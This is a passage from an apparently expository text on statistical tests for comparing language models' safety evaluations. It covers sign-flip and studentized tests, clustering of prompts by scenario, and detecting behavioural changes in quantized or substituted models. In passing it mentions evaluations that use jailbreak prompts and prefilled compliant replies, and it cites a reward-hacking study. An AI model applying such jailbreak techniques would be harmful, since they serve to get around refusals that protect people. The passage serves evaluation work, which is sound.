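The usual remedy is to change the test statistic. Instead of the difference in means, the analyst uses a **studentized statistic**, which is the difference divided by its own estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}} .$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean scores, and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the sample variances. The analyst recomputes the fraction, including the denominator, after every shuffle. In the example with 1,000 and 100 runs, the denominator is about 0.20 for the real labels and about 0.12 for the shuffled ones. Dividing by it puts each difference in units of its own uncertainty. If the means are equal, the real and shuffled statistics both follow a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the rejection rate returns to about 5%.

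Chung and Romano prove this for two independent samples. If the two distributions are identical, the test's guarantee is exact at any sample size, because it holds for any statistic. If only the means are equal, the false-rejection rate approaches the stated rate as both samples grow. Their theorem also covers medians and many other quantities, as long as the analyst can estimate the standard error consistently. They credit the idea to a 1993 paper by Neuhaus on censored data, and Janssen applied it to means in 1997. In the earnings experiment, the studentized test rejected at close to the stated rate whatever the proportion of men.

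Wu and Ding prove a related result for randomized experiments with fixed units, where only the assignment is random. Their studentized test is exact for the sharp null. For the average null, its false-rejection rate in large samples is *at most* the stated rate, whereas the rate for Chung and Romano's test approaches the stated rate. Wu and Ding's rate can be lower because the usual standard error is too large when effects vary among the units, which is similar to the surplus in the flip variance. The data can't show by how much, because nobody sees the same unit under both treatments.

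Wu and Ding's reanalysis of an exercise experiment shows that the choice of statistic can change a test's result. Charness and Gneezy had randomly assigned 120 students to receive no payment, a small payment or a large payment for going to the gym. The change in weekly visits was about ten times as variable with the large payment as with none. Wu and Ding tested whether the average change without payment equalled the mean of the averages for the two paid groups. A randomization test with the classical *F* statistic, which uses one pooled variance for all groups, gave a p-value of 1.59%. The studentized version gave 0.27%, so only the studentized test rejected the hypothesis at their 1% threshold. When the hypothesis was that all three averages were equal, the *F* statistic gave the smaller p-value, 0.01% against 0.49%, so the unstudentized test is not always the more cautious one.

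When three or more treatments are compared, unequal variances can produce too many small p-values even if the groups are the same size. In Wu and Ding's simulations of this case, the *F* statistic had this problem at every sample size they tried. The studentized test also had it with five units per group, but was much closer to its stated error rate with 20 or 40. However, the simulations used normally distributed outcomes, for which large-sample approximations become accurate at relatively small sample sizes.

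#### Studentizing the paired test

For two models that answer the same prompts, the studentized statistic is the familiar paired *t*-statistic, the average difference divided by the standard error of the differences. Its square is

$$t^2 = \frac{n(n-1)\,\bar d^{\,2}}{\sum d_i^2 - n\,\bar d^{\,2}} .$$

Studentizing an ordinary sign-flip test leaves its two-sided p-value unchanged. Flipping signs never changes $\sum d_i^2$, so $t^2$ varies between relabellings only through $\bar d$, and it rises whenever $|\bar d|$ rises. The same relabellings therefore match or exceed the real result whether the test uses $|\bar d|$ or $|t|$.

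This is consistent with the theorems. The unpaired test needed correcting because shuffling the labels changed the variance. In the paired test with randomly drawn prompts, swapping labels within pairs already gives the right variance in large samples. *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (Dobler, 2019) gives the result for independently drawn pairs: the test using the paired *t*-statistic with random label swaps is exact if the two scores in each pair are exchangeable, and its false-rejection rate approaches the stated rate as the number of pairs grows if only the means are equal.

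Wu and Ding's theorem for grouped units requires a limited number of large groups, so it does not apply to fixed pairs. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (Fogarty, 2016) covers this case. The studentized test is exact for the sharp null, and in large samples its false-rejection rate for the average effect does not exceed the stated rate. Fogarty focuses on observational studies, where one member of a pair may have been more likely than the other to receive the treatment. To allow for this, the analyst flips signs with a biased coin and subtracts the bias from each difference. The sum of squares then no longer stays constant when signs flip, so studentizing does change the result. Without studentizing, the test can reject too often when effects vary, even in large samples, although Fogarty finds the distortion is small.

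Studentizing does not help in either of the two paired cases above. The test for models with opposite weaknesses remains conservative because the standard error of the differences still includes the prompt effects. With rare severe harm on 50 prompts, the test still rejects 24% of the time.

Replacing the coin tosses with the standard *t*-table makes the second problem worse. In the 60.5% of evaluations that contain none of A's dangerous prompts, four mild failures by B are enough for the *t*-test to reject the null hypothesis. Overall, the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 46% of the time.

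No other denominator can fix this at *n* = 50. Suppose the data are 44 zeros and six scores of 1 for B. We would expect these data if A never does any harm, but they are also quite likely if A does severe harm on 1% of prompts. The variance that would distinguish the two cases comes almost entirely from answers that are not in the sample. The theorems describe the limit as the number of prompts grows, and they don't establish how many prompts are enough. The evaluator needs more prompts, prompts that target the severe failures, or outside knowledge about how often such failures occur.

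### Ding's paradox

As the 86 matched pairs discussed earlier showed, Neyman's test can reject the average null when Fisher's test does not reject the sharp null. The sharp null implies the average null, so if the average null is false, the sharp null must be false too. Ding calls this mismatch between the tests a paradox and finds it in completely randomized, stratified, matched-pair and factorial experiments.

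In one of Ding's simulations, half of 100 units received a treatment with a small positive average effect. Neyman's test rejected its null hypothesis in 512 of 1,000 random assignments. Fisher's test rejected its own in 497 of those 512 and in no others. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum had written that in most cases the disagreement between Fisher and Neyman was "entirely without technical consequence", and Ding presents the paradox as evidence against that claim.

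For paired data, the cause is the gap between the two variances. In large samples, the flip variance exceeds Neyman's by

$$\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{n} .$$

When the models really differ on average, the sign-flip test uses a slightly larger standard error than Neyman's and has slightly less power. In the 200-prompt example, the sign-flip variance is 0.000600 and Neyman's is 0.000582. With a normal approximation for both, the p-value is 0.0143 for the sign-flip test and 0.0129 for Neyman's, a gap so small that it will rarely change the conclusion.

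The gap can be much larger when the effects are large compared with the noise. In Ding's most striking example, Harvard undergraduates built paper helicopters with different paper, paperclips, wings and folds, and timed 32 flights. Of the 15 effects and combinations of effects they could test, seven were significant at 5% with Neyman's method and two with Fisher's. The sharp null here is that none of the four design choices affects any flight, so Fisher's test of the paper type treats the variation due to the wings and folds as chance. A safety evaluator who varied the system prompt, content filter and model together could miss effects in the same way.

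Wu and Ding cite a comment by Loh, Richardson and Robins whose title calls the paradox "apparent". There is no contradiction, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true, and tests of different hypotheses can have different power. The average null is true whenever the sharp null is true, so any valid test of the average null is also a valid test of the sharp null. An analyst who chose Neyman's test in advance and found a significant result could therefore reject both hypotheses.

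Another response to the paradox is to studentize, which puts Neyman's standard error into Fisher's test. Ding replies that studentizing was designed to correct the false-rejection rate in experiments with unequal groups, whereas the paradox also occurs with equal groups. Ding adds that studentizing makes no difference for pass/fail outcomes. By the algebra above, it also doesn't change the two-sided p-value for graded scores on shared prompts.

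Ding does not conclude that Neyman's test is better. It has more power but relies on large-sample approximations, which can be a serious problem in a small evaluation. If A fails and B passes on all five prompts in a set, every difference is +1, so the spread around the average is zero and Neyman's test gives a p-value of zero. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Yet if both models fail each prompt half the time, a result this lopsided in either direction occurs about once in 500 evaluations.

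## Runs, prompts or scenarios: the unit whose labels are swapped

Every relabelling so far has swapped the two models' scores one prompt at a time. An evaluator who runs each model several times per prompt can instead swap the labels on individual runs, and one who writes many prompts from the same scenario can swap all of that scenario's scores together. The choice doesn't affect the observed gap between the models, but it changes the null hypothesis and usually the p-value.

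### Three ways to relabel the same results

A **scenario** here means one harmful request, which an evaluator words as several prompts. Suppose A and B each answer every prompt *R* times. The analyst can then choose the run, the prompt or the scenario as the unit whose labels are swapped.

| Unit | One relabelling | What the null hypothesis must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Pool the 2*R* runs on each prompt and deal *R* of them to each model at random | On each prompt, all 2*R* runs are exchangeable |
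| Prompt | Toss a coin for each prompt, and on tails swap all of A's runs with all of B's | On each prompt, swapping the two sets of runs leaves their joint distribution unchanged |
| Scenario | Toss a coin for each scenario, and on tails swap the models on all its prompts | On each scenario, swapping the two sets of results leaves their joint distribution unchanged |

The units (prompts in the first two rows, scenarios in the third) must also be independent of one another. If all runs are independent and the models have the same score distribution on every prompt, all three guarantees hold.

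The guarantees required of the null hypothesis get weaker down the table. Every scenario swap is a combination of prompt swaps, and every prompt swap is one of the ways to relabel the runs. The "randomization hypothesis" of Ritzwoller and colleagues is therefore a weaker condition on the null hypothesis when the group of relabellings is smaller.

The first two rows can differ when a provider stores answers. Suppose A and B are identical and fail every prompt half the time, but the provider saves each model's first answer to a prompt and returns it for the other nine runs. Swapping A's ten runs with B's as a group is still valid. Shuffling the 20 runs for each prompt individually treats them as 20 separate results, and with many prompts a nominal 5% test then rejects about 65% of the time.

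Researchers have swapped labels between individual runs, prompts and whole scenarios. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) shuffles individual runs. It draws independent answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it, pools them, and tests whether the two distributions of answers are identical. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) samples five answers to each prompt with errors in the text and five without, and swaps the two conditions for a whole test item. Some items have two prompts, which list the answer options in different orders, so one swap moves ten answers from each condition. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses 54 versions of each prompt and swaps all the answers to them as one block. *FDE-Bench* flips the labels of whole families of tasks because the tasks in a family share structure.

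The general theory comes partly from brain imaging, where several measurements may come from one person or one family. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling within a block of related observations from treating the block as a whole, which for sign flips means reversing every sign in it at once. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends this to blocks within blocks. The analyst needs to know which observations are related but not how strongly. Respecting the blocks leaves fewer relabellings available, which can make real effects harder to detect.

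### Ten runs per prompt

The two models with opposite weaknesses show how much the choice of unit matters. A fails with probability 0.9 on half of the 200 fixed prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and B does the reverse. Suppose each model answers every prompt ten times.

On a prompt with effect $\tau_i$ and run-to-run variance $v_i$, the mean difference has these expected variances:

$$\underbrace{\frac{v_i}{R}}_{\text{true, fixed set}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{v_i}{R}+\frac{\tau_i^2}{2R-1}}_{\text{shuffling runs}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{v_i}{R}+\tau_i^2}_{\text{flipping the prompt}}$$

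The middle formula follows from pooling the runs. A run picked at random from the pool has variance $v_i/2$ from noise and $\tau_i^2/4$ from the gap between the two models. Averaging *R* runs divides both by *R*, and subtracting one such average from another doubles them, which gives $v_i/R + \tau_i^2/(2R)$. The exact denominator of the second term is 2*R* − 1 because the analyst assigns runs to the two groups without replacement.

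In the example, $v_i$ is 0.18 and $\tau_i^2$ is 0.64 on every prompt. With ten runs, the three variances are 0.018, 0.052 and 0.658. Dividing each by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard errors in the middle row of this table.

| Runs per model and prompt | True value for the fixed set | Shuffling runs | Flipping prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
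| 100 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.057 |

With one run per model, the run shuffle and the prompt flip are the same. As the number of runs grows, the true standard error shrinks because the noise averages out. The run shuffle's standard error shrinks too, because each shuffled group becomes a large random sample from the same pool, so both groups have nearly the same mean. A prompt flip keeps all of A's runs together, so the difference on a prompt is close to +0.8 or −0.8 after every flip, however many runs there are.

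Suppose the evaluator observes a gap of four percentage points. Shuffling runs gives a p-value of about 0.01, and flipping prompts gives about 0.49.

Neither method is well calibrated for the fixed-set average null, which is true in this example. The run shuffle rejects it about once in 1,000 evaluations, and the prompt flip practically never does. Adding runs doesn't fix the run shuffle, because its standard error settles at about 1.7 times the true value.

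If the 200 prompts are instead independent draws from a population with equal shares of the two kinds, the correct standard error is 0.057. Flipping prompts then works as intended, but shuffling runs rejects a true null hypothesis about the population average roughly 58% of the time. Shuffling runs therefore rejects a true null too rarely when testing the average over the list and far too often when testing the average over the population.

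With the average squared difference as the test statistic, the run shuffle can also detect differences that cancel out across prompts. This statistic is about 0.66 in the real data and about 0.05 after shuffling runs, so the test easily rejects the sharp null. Flipping prompts never changes a squared difference, so the p-value from a prompt-flipping test with this statistic is always 1.

### Many prompts from a few scenarios

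Swapping the model labels separately for each prompt gave the right answer for the population because the prompts were independent draws. They would not be independent if an evaluator instead drew 24 scenarios at random and wrote 20 paraphrases of each. If model A is weaker than model B on one paraphrase, it is probably weaker on most of the other 19.

Write $\sigma_d^2$ for the variance of the difference on a prompt, *m* for the number of prompts per scenario, and $\rho$ for the share of that variance that comes from the choice of scenario. Two differences from the same scenario then have covariance $\rho\sigma_d^2$, and each prompt shares its scenario with *m* − 1 others. Across repeated draws of scenarios, the average difference therefore has variance

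$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Flipping a separate coin for each of the 480 prompts swaps labels independently even within a scenario, so the covariances average out to zero. If the models are equal on average over the population, the flip variance is only $\sigma_d^2/n$. In large samples, the consequences are roughly as follows.

| Share of variance from the scenario ($\rho$) | Independent prompts that the 480 are worth | How often a nominal 5% test rejects a true population average null |
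|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 166 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 72 | 45% |
| 1 | 24 | 66% |

Writing more paraphrases makes this worse, because the flip variance keeps falling while the true variance can't fall below the part that comes from having only 24 scenarios.

The problem arises only when the evaluator wants to generalize to new scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which draws up to 50 answers per question, treats all the answers to one prompt as a single unit because "generations of one prompt are correlated". They are correlated if the prompt could have been a different one. When the prompts are fixed, fresh runs are independent, so an evaluator who makes a claim only about those prompts can treat each run as a separate unit under the sharp null, even if all the runs come from one scenario.

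Related prompts are common. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) measured how strongly the prompts in several popular benchmarks cluster by meaning. On its scale, 0.5 indicates random scatter and values near 1 indicate strong clustering, and every benchmark scored above 0.6. It also notes that people often build adversarial prompts step by step around a known vulnerability. These figures describe the prompts' text, whereas $\rho$ depends on how similar the differences *between two models* are from one prompt to another. The differences measured on two near-duplicate prompts can still have little in common if most of the variation is run-to-run noise.

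One remedy is a standard error that allows for the clusters. Miller gives one for paired differences, and *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) uses the same approach for 6,684 pairs of test items that come from only 115 templates. A randomization test can allow for clusters by averaging the differences within each scenario and flipping the sign of that average. If the scenarios are independent and their average differences are symmetric around zero, the five-step proof applies with scenarios in place of prompts.

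Without exact symmetry, the test needs many scenarios, none of which supplies a large share of the prompts. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) gives a condition of this kind for regression: the squares of the clusters' shares of the data must add up to nearly zero. For 24 scenarios of equal size, the sum is 0.04. If one scenario supplies 100 of 200 prompts and ten others supply 10 each, the sum is 0.275, about the same as for four scenarios of equal size.

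Larger units also leave fewer signs to flip. In a pilot experiment, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares two ways of training a model, using three pairs of training runs. The three differences, 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all have the same sign, but three signs can be arranged in only eight ways, so the two-sided p-value is 0.25, the lowest possible. Pooling the prompts gives a p-value of 0.41, so a smaller unit doesn't always produce a smaller p-value. The paper reports the pooled figure only as a description, because testing the same trained models on more prompts doesn't substitute for more training runs.

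In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compare 13 models that write code in seven programming languages. To test whether the models differ at all, they shuffle the models' names separately for each problem in each language. To find out which pairs differ, they use the whole problem as the unit and resample problems, because results for the same problem in different languages are correlated. One of their two competitions has only 10 problems, which they acknowledge leaves the pairwise tests little power.

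### 480 biomedical prompts from 24 scenarios

Zhu and colleagues use scenarios as the unit in BioDisclose, released in July 2026. Its 480 prompts are 20 versions of each of 24 scenarios, and each of five AI systems answered every prompt once. The main outcome is whether a response discloses detailed technical information. For each pair of systems, Zhu and colleagues calculate the difference in disclosure rates on each scenario, then flip the signs of the 24 differences.

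Five systems make ten pairs, so the ten p-values are adjusted with Holm's correction for multiple tests. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next smallest by nine and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. This limits the chance of even one false rejection among the ten tests to 5%, if each test is valid.

Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed on 44 prompts (9.2%) and GPT-5.6-Sol on 103 (21.5%), with an adjusted p-value of 0.036. The unadjusted value is about 0.012, which the correction multiplied by three because it was the eighth smallest of the ten p-values. Swapping the model labels separately for each of the 480 prompts would have given a p-value below 0.000002, regardless of which prompts both models disclosed on.

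The published results also show roughly how much the grouping matters. Zhu and colleagues resample scenarios to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap, which runs from 2.9 to 21.0 percentage points. This interval implies a variance between 3.5 and 6.3 times what 480 unrelated prompts would give, so the 480 prompts provide about as much evidence about new scenarios as roughly 75 to 135 independent prompts would.

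GPT disclosed more often than Claude in four of the six domains. Claude disclosed more often on human gene editing, on 24 of 80 prompts to GPT's 11. Neither disclosed anything on pathogen biology, so those four scenarios do not affect the p-value. Gene editing also has only four scenarios, so a scenario-level test within that domain could not give a p-value below 0.125, and Claude's higher count there could come from a single scenario.

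The sign flips require that, on every scenario, the difference is as likely to favour one system as the other. Zhu and colleagues state the null hypothesis as "no systematic model difference", which most readers would probably take to mean only that neither system discloses more *on average*. If Claude were reliably worse on half the scenarios and GPT equally worse on the other half, the average difference would be zero, but the hypothesis behind the flips would be false for these 24 scenarios.

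The two readings are closer if the scenarios are random draws from a population. The flips are then justified if the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero across that population or, with enough scenarios, if they merely average zero. This reading is also more useful here because the systems ran at the setting that minimizes random variation, with one response per prompt, so most of the chance in the test must come from the choice of scenarios. But experts wrote the scenarios, and Zhu and colleagues say that their intervals do not cover "all possible biomedical misuse requests". The p-value is reasonable evidence that Claude would also disclose less on average in another set of scenarios like these. It doesn't support their statement that significant results indicate "consistent separation across the evaluated scenarios", which the gene-editing results contradict.

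In one of the other comparisons, DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed 12.5 points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The interval of 0.4 to 24.0 points excludes zero, but the p-value is 0.056. This mismatch comes from the small variance gap behind Ding's paradox. Flipping adds 12.5²/24 to the variance that resampling gives, which raises the standard error from about 6.0 to 6.5 points, enough to move the p-value above 0.05. Holm's correction doesn't explain the mismatch, because it leaves the largest of the ten p-values unchanged unless a smaller one exceeds it after adjustment.

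### Pairing by question or by repeat

An analyst can also swap the labels for a complete repeat of the evaluation, flipping all its prompts together. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this in addition to the usual flips. Its method, PoolDPP, draws a pool of candidate answers to each question and selects a varied subset. The study repeats the drawing 100 times and compares PoolDPP with K-means, which sorts the same candidates into clusters and takes the most likely answer from each.

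The question-paired test averages over the 100 repeats and flips the sign of each question's difference. The pool-paired test averages over the questions and flips the sign of each repeat's difference.

| Comparison with K-means | Gap | p, paired by question | p, paired by pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 school mathematics problems: at least one correct answer selected | +1.0 point | 0.22 | 0.00007 |
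| 100 ambiguous database queries: share of valid interpretations found | +0.5 points | 0.54 | below 0.00001 |

The two rows use different versions of PoolDPP, but within each row both tests analyse the same gap. On the mathematics problems, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.8 points across questions and 0.25 points across pools. PoolDPP is almost certainly better than K-means on average on these 50 problems, but it is unclear whether it would be better on 50 others. The study's primary test is the question-paired one, which makes sense for a method that people will use on new questions.

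Flipping whole repeats also removes the surplus variance in the 10-run example. Suppose the analyst numbers each model's runs from 1 to 10 before seeing the scores, then averages the difference between the models over all 200 prompts for each number. The effects of +0.8 and −0.8 cancel within each of the ten averages, so they add no variance when the signs of the averages are flipped. The implied standard error is about 0.009, the true value for the fixed set.

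This tests the null hypothesis that the two models have the same average score on this fixed set of prompts. When that hypothesis is true, the test rejects it at close to the stated rate, which neither shuffling runs nor flipping prompts could ensure. The test needs independent repeats, at least six to reject at the 5% level. The average differences between the models must also be roughly symmetric around zero when the null hypothesis is true. This is a mild assumption with 200 pass/fail prompts, but a few rare, very severe scores could violate it.

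## When "no difference on any prompt" is the right question

Two models from different developers have different training data and safety training. The sharp null, that they have exactly the same failure probability on all 200 prompts, is therefore hardly credible even before a test. A low p-value then shows mainly that the evaluator collected enough data to detect a difference.

The sharp null is more useful when the second model is supposed to be the same as the first. A developer may evaluate a model at full precision and then release a **quantized** copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A company that sells access to a model by name may switch to a cheaper one, and its customers see only the text it returns. Engineers may change the serving software in ways that should not affect the answers. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early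 September 2025, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation.

In each case, the original's safety evaluation applies to the copy only if the copy behaves in nearly the same way. An equal failure rate is not enough, because a copy could refuse more requests about fraud and fewer about explosives and still have the same failure rate as the original.

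Capability tests can miss such changes. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of small models and storage formats. In nine of them, answer quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found the same pattern after changing one line of serving software so that a model used fewer of its internal subnetworks for each token. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 1.8 points. But under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the change turned 101 of one model's 472 responses from safe to harmful and about 14 from harmful to safe. Two runs of the unchanged model differed on 20 responses, 9 in one direction and 11 in the other.

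### Testing for a drop in the average

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, designed a test for compressed and re-served models. They ran versions of Llama and Mistral models on six capability benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They compared each version with the original using a one-sided exact McNemar test, so only a decline counts as evidence.

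Kübler and colleagues test whether the two versions have equal accuracy over a population from which the questions are independent draws, not whether they behave alike on every question. Their null hypothesis is therefore the population average null, and the coin tosses provide a valid test of it for right/wrong scores.

With several benchmarks, the null hypothesis is equal accuracy on each of them. They combine the results in three ways:

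- The **pooled** test treats all the questions as one large benchmark.
- The **max drop** test divides each benchmark's decline by its standard error, takes the largest result, and simulates coin tosses to see how often chance produces one as large.
- **Fisher's method** computes a p-value for each benchmark and combines their logarithms.

They flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule guarantees a false-rejection rate of at most 15%, although the rate in their simulations was lower. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

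| Version | Only original correct | Only new version correct | Pooled p | Max drop p | Scores changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.3% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 2.4% |
| 8-bit weights only | 577 | 549 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 4.5% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 8.7% |
| 8-bit attention memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 9.0% |
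| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | <0.00001 | <0.00001 | 12.6% |

The test can detect small losses in accuracy. The version with 8-bit attention memory lost only 0.79 points, and for a 70-billion-parameter model the pooled test detected a loss of 0.29 points (p = 0.025). Both versions would have passed under a rule that allows any loss below two points.

The version with 8-bit weights shows why the combination method matters. On the GPQA science questions, the original got 17 right that the 8-bit version missed, and the 8-bit version got 4 right that the original missed. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, the 8-bit version led 163 to 138. Pooling the benchmarks hides the GPQA result, but the max drop test picks it out. Because the study included 13 compressed versions, a p-value of 0.014 for one of them is weak evidence of a real decline. Still, pooling could hide a drop in one hazard category of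 a safety evaluation in the same way.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions whose scores are unlikely to change, because these cost money and add nothing to the test. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 of 12,032 questions on which its score never varied. Dropping such questions would be risky in a safety evaluation. The 4-bit version changed 2,472 scores, including 356 on questions that the trimming removed. In a safety evaluation, a change like that could mean that the copy answers a request the original always refuses, which is the failure an evaluator most needs to find.

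### Answers that change while the average stays put

The FP8 version changed 2,201 scores, but its accuracy hardly changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had described this pattern in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They called the changes **flips** and proposed judging compressed models by the share of answers that flip as well as by accuracy. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without compression, as the first two rows of the table show, and that "there is no principled way to formulate a null hypothesis about flips".

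The pattern also appears in safety data. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three small chat models with their quantized copies. In one experiment, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests and tested whether the model carried on. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B produced harmful output exactly as often as the original, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +3 percentage points. Kaya treats two models as equivalent if this interval lies within five points of zero, so these two qualify. But the label changed between harmful and not harmful on 104 requests, 52 in each direction.

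Other copies did shift on average. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 6.2 percentage points more often than its original. The 4-bit Llama complied 10.3 percentage points less often than its original on 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer.

Averaging over models can also hide changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average share of safe requests that models refused rose from 18.6% to 19.1% after 4-bit quantization. But four models changed significantly, including one that rose by 22.4 points and another that fell by 15.2.

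A changed label on a single prompt is evidence that quantization had an effect on that prompt, at least at the setting Kaya used, where the model always picks the likeliest next token. When Kaya reran 100 prompts on two of the original models, they gave identical text, so a changed label came from the copy. Kaya argues that a changed label is not evidence of an effect, because even 8-bit copies changed 3% to 10% of labels without a clear shift in the rate. This is right about the rate but too strong for individual prompts.

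That setting can turn a tiny change into a large one. Suppose the original is 50.1% likely to open with a refusal and the copy 49.9%. If each model always takes the likelier opening, the original refuses every time and the copy complies every time. If the models sample, as deployed models usually do, their refusal rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator checking whether a copy is safe to deploy should therefore compare the two at the deployed settings, using several runs per prompt.

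### Detecting differences that cancel

As the two models with opposite weaknesses showed, changes that cancel out leave the average difference near zero, however many runs the evaluator collects.

Squaring the differences before adding them up stops them from cancelling:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 .$$

With one run per model and prompt this doesn't help, because sign flips never change *Q* and p is always 1.

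Repeated runs solve the problem as long as the analyst shuffles individual runs within each prompt. Suppose an original model and its copy each answer six prompts four times.

| Failures in four runs | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| **Copy** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| **Difference** | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

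Both models fail in 11 of 24 runs. The average difference is zero, so a test based on it gives p = 1. The squared differences in the counts add up to 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 38.

To find the p-value for that sum, pool the eight runs on each prompt and deal four to each model. There are 70 ways to do this. Every prompt here has either three or five failures among its eight runs, and in both cases 10 of the 70 deals produce a gap of three and the other 60 a gap of one. A shuffled prompt therefore contributes 9 with probability 1/7 and 1 with probability 6/7. The total reaches 38 only if at least four of the six prompts have a gap of three, so

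$$p = \frac{\binom{6}{4}6^2 + \binom{6}{5}6 + 1}{7^6} = \frac{577}{117{,}649} \approx 0.005 .$$

Six prompts and 48 runs are enough to reject the hypothesis that the copy behaves like the original on every prompt, even though the two have the same failure rate.

#### Flips in excess of reruns

The same calculation answers the objection that flips have no null hypothesis. Let the original fail a prompt with probability $p_i$ and the copy with probability $q_i$. If the runs are independent, one run of each disagree with probability $p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)$. Two runs of the original disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, and two runs of the copy with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

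$$(p_i - q_i)^2 = \tau_i^2 .$$

The sharp null therefore implies that a run of the original and a run of the copy disagree as often as two runs of the same model. Any excess is the average squared prompt effect. In the six-prompt example, the original and the copy disagree in 67% of the possible pairings of runs, while two runs of the same model disagree in 36%. The 31-point excess corresponds to a typical prompt effect of about 55 points. When runs are shuffled within prompts, this excess rises and falls with *Q*, so both give the same p-value.

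*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who already subtract a baseline of this kind. They count only the flips beyond those that restarts and changes of engine or batch produce.

If reruns of the FP8 version of Llama differ as rarely as reruns of the original, the excess is about 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points. The typical effect on a question is then about 27 points, even though accuracy changes by only 0.04 points.

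Moving from eight GPUs to one gives an excess of about 1.1 points by the same calculation. The rerun changed none of the 5,761 scores on BIG-Bench Hard, while the move to one GPU changed 71. The move would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the order of additions affects the rounding. The sharp null, read literally, is false even for this change, so a sensitive enough test will reject it. The evaluator has to decide which changes count as neutral and compare the copy with those.

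Kübler and colleagues collected data that could be used to test for differences that cancel out in the average. They ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on each question 24 times, eight times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. But they averaged the 24 scores and flipped the sign of each question's difference, which detects only a change in the average. Shuffling the runs within each question and effort level would also have tested for differences that cancel out. They also say that the sign flips control false rejections at any sample size when the models "perform equally well". For averaged scores, that exact guarantee requires the stronger sharp null.

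#### What the squared differences cost

*Q* is a poor choice when every effect points the same way. Suppose an original fails each of 200 prompts 10% of the time, a copy fails each 15% of the time, and the evaluator runs both models ten times per prompt. If the evaluator shuffles within prompts and tests at the 5% level, the average difference detects the decline in more than 99% of evaluations and *Q* in only about 30%. Now suppose the copy fails 30% of the time and the original 10% on half the prompts, and the rates are reversed on the other half. *Q* then detects the difference practically every time, and the average difference does so in about 4% of evaluations. An evaluator who worries about both kinds of change can run both tests at the 2.5% level.

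An evaluator with only one run per prompt can still look for differences that cancel between categories. Suppose that, of 24 discordant prompts, the copy alone fails on 12 about weapons and the original alone fails on 12 about fraud. The overall p-value is 1, but the 12-to-0 split within each category has a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.001 after correcting for two tests. The evaluator must choose the categories before seeing the results, and this approach still misses differences that cancel within a category.

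### Which model is behind the interface?

A customer who suspects a substitution can't inspect the weights, but can compare the interface's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that, on every prompt in use, the interface and the trusted copy produce each possible answer with the same probability. This is the sharp null applied to the text of the answers, so it is stricter than equality of safety scores.

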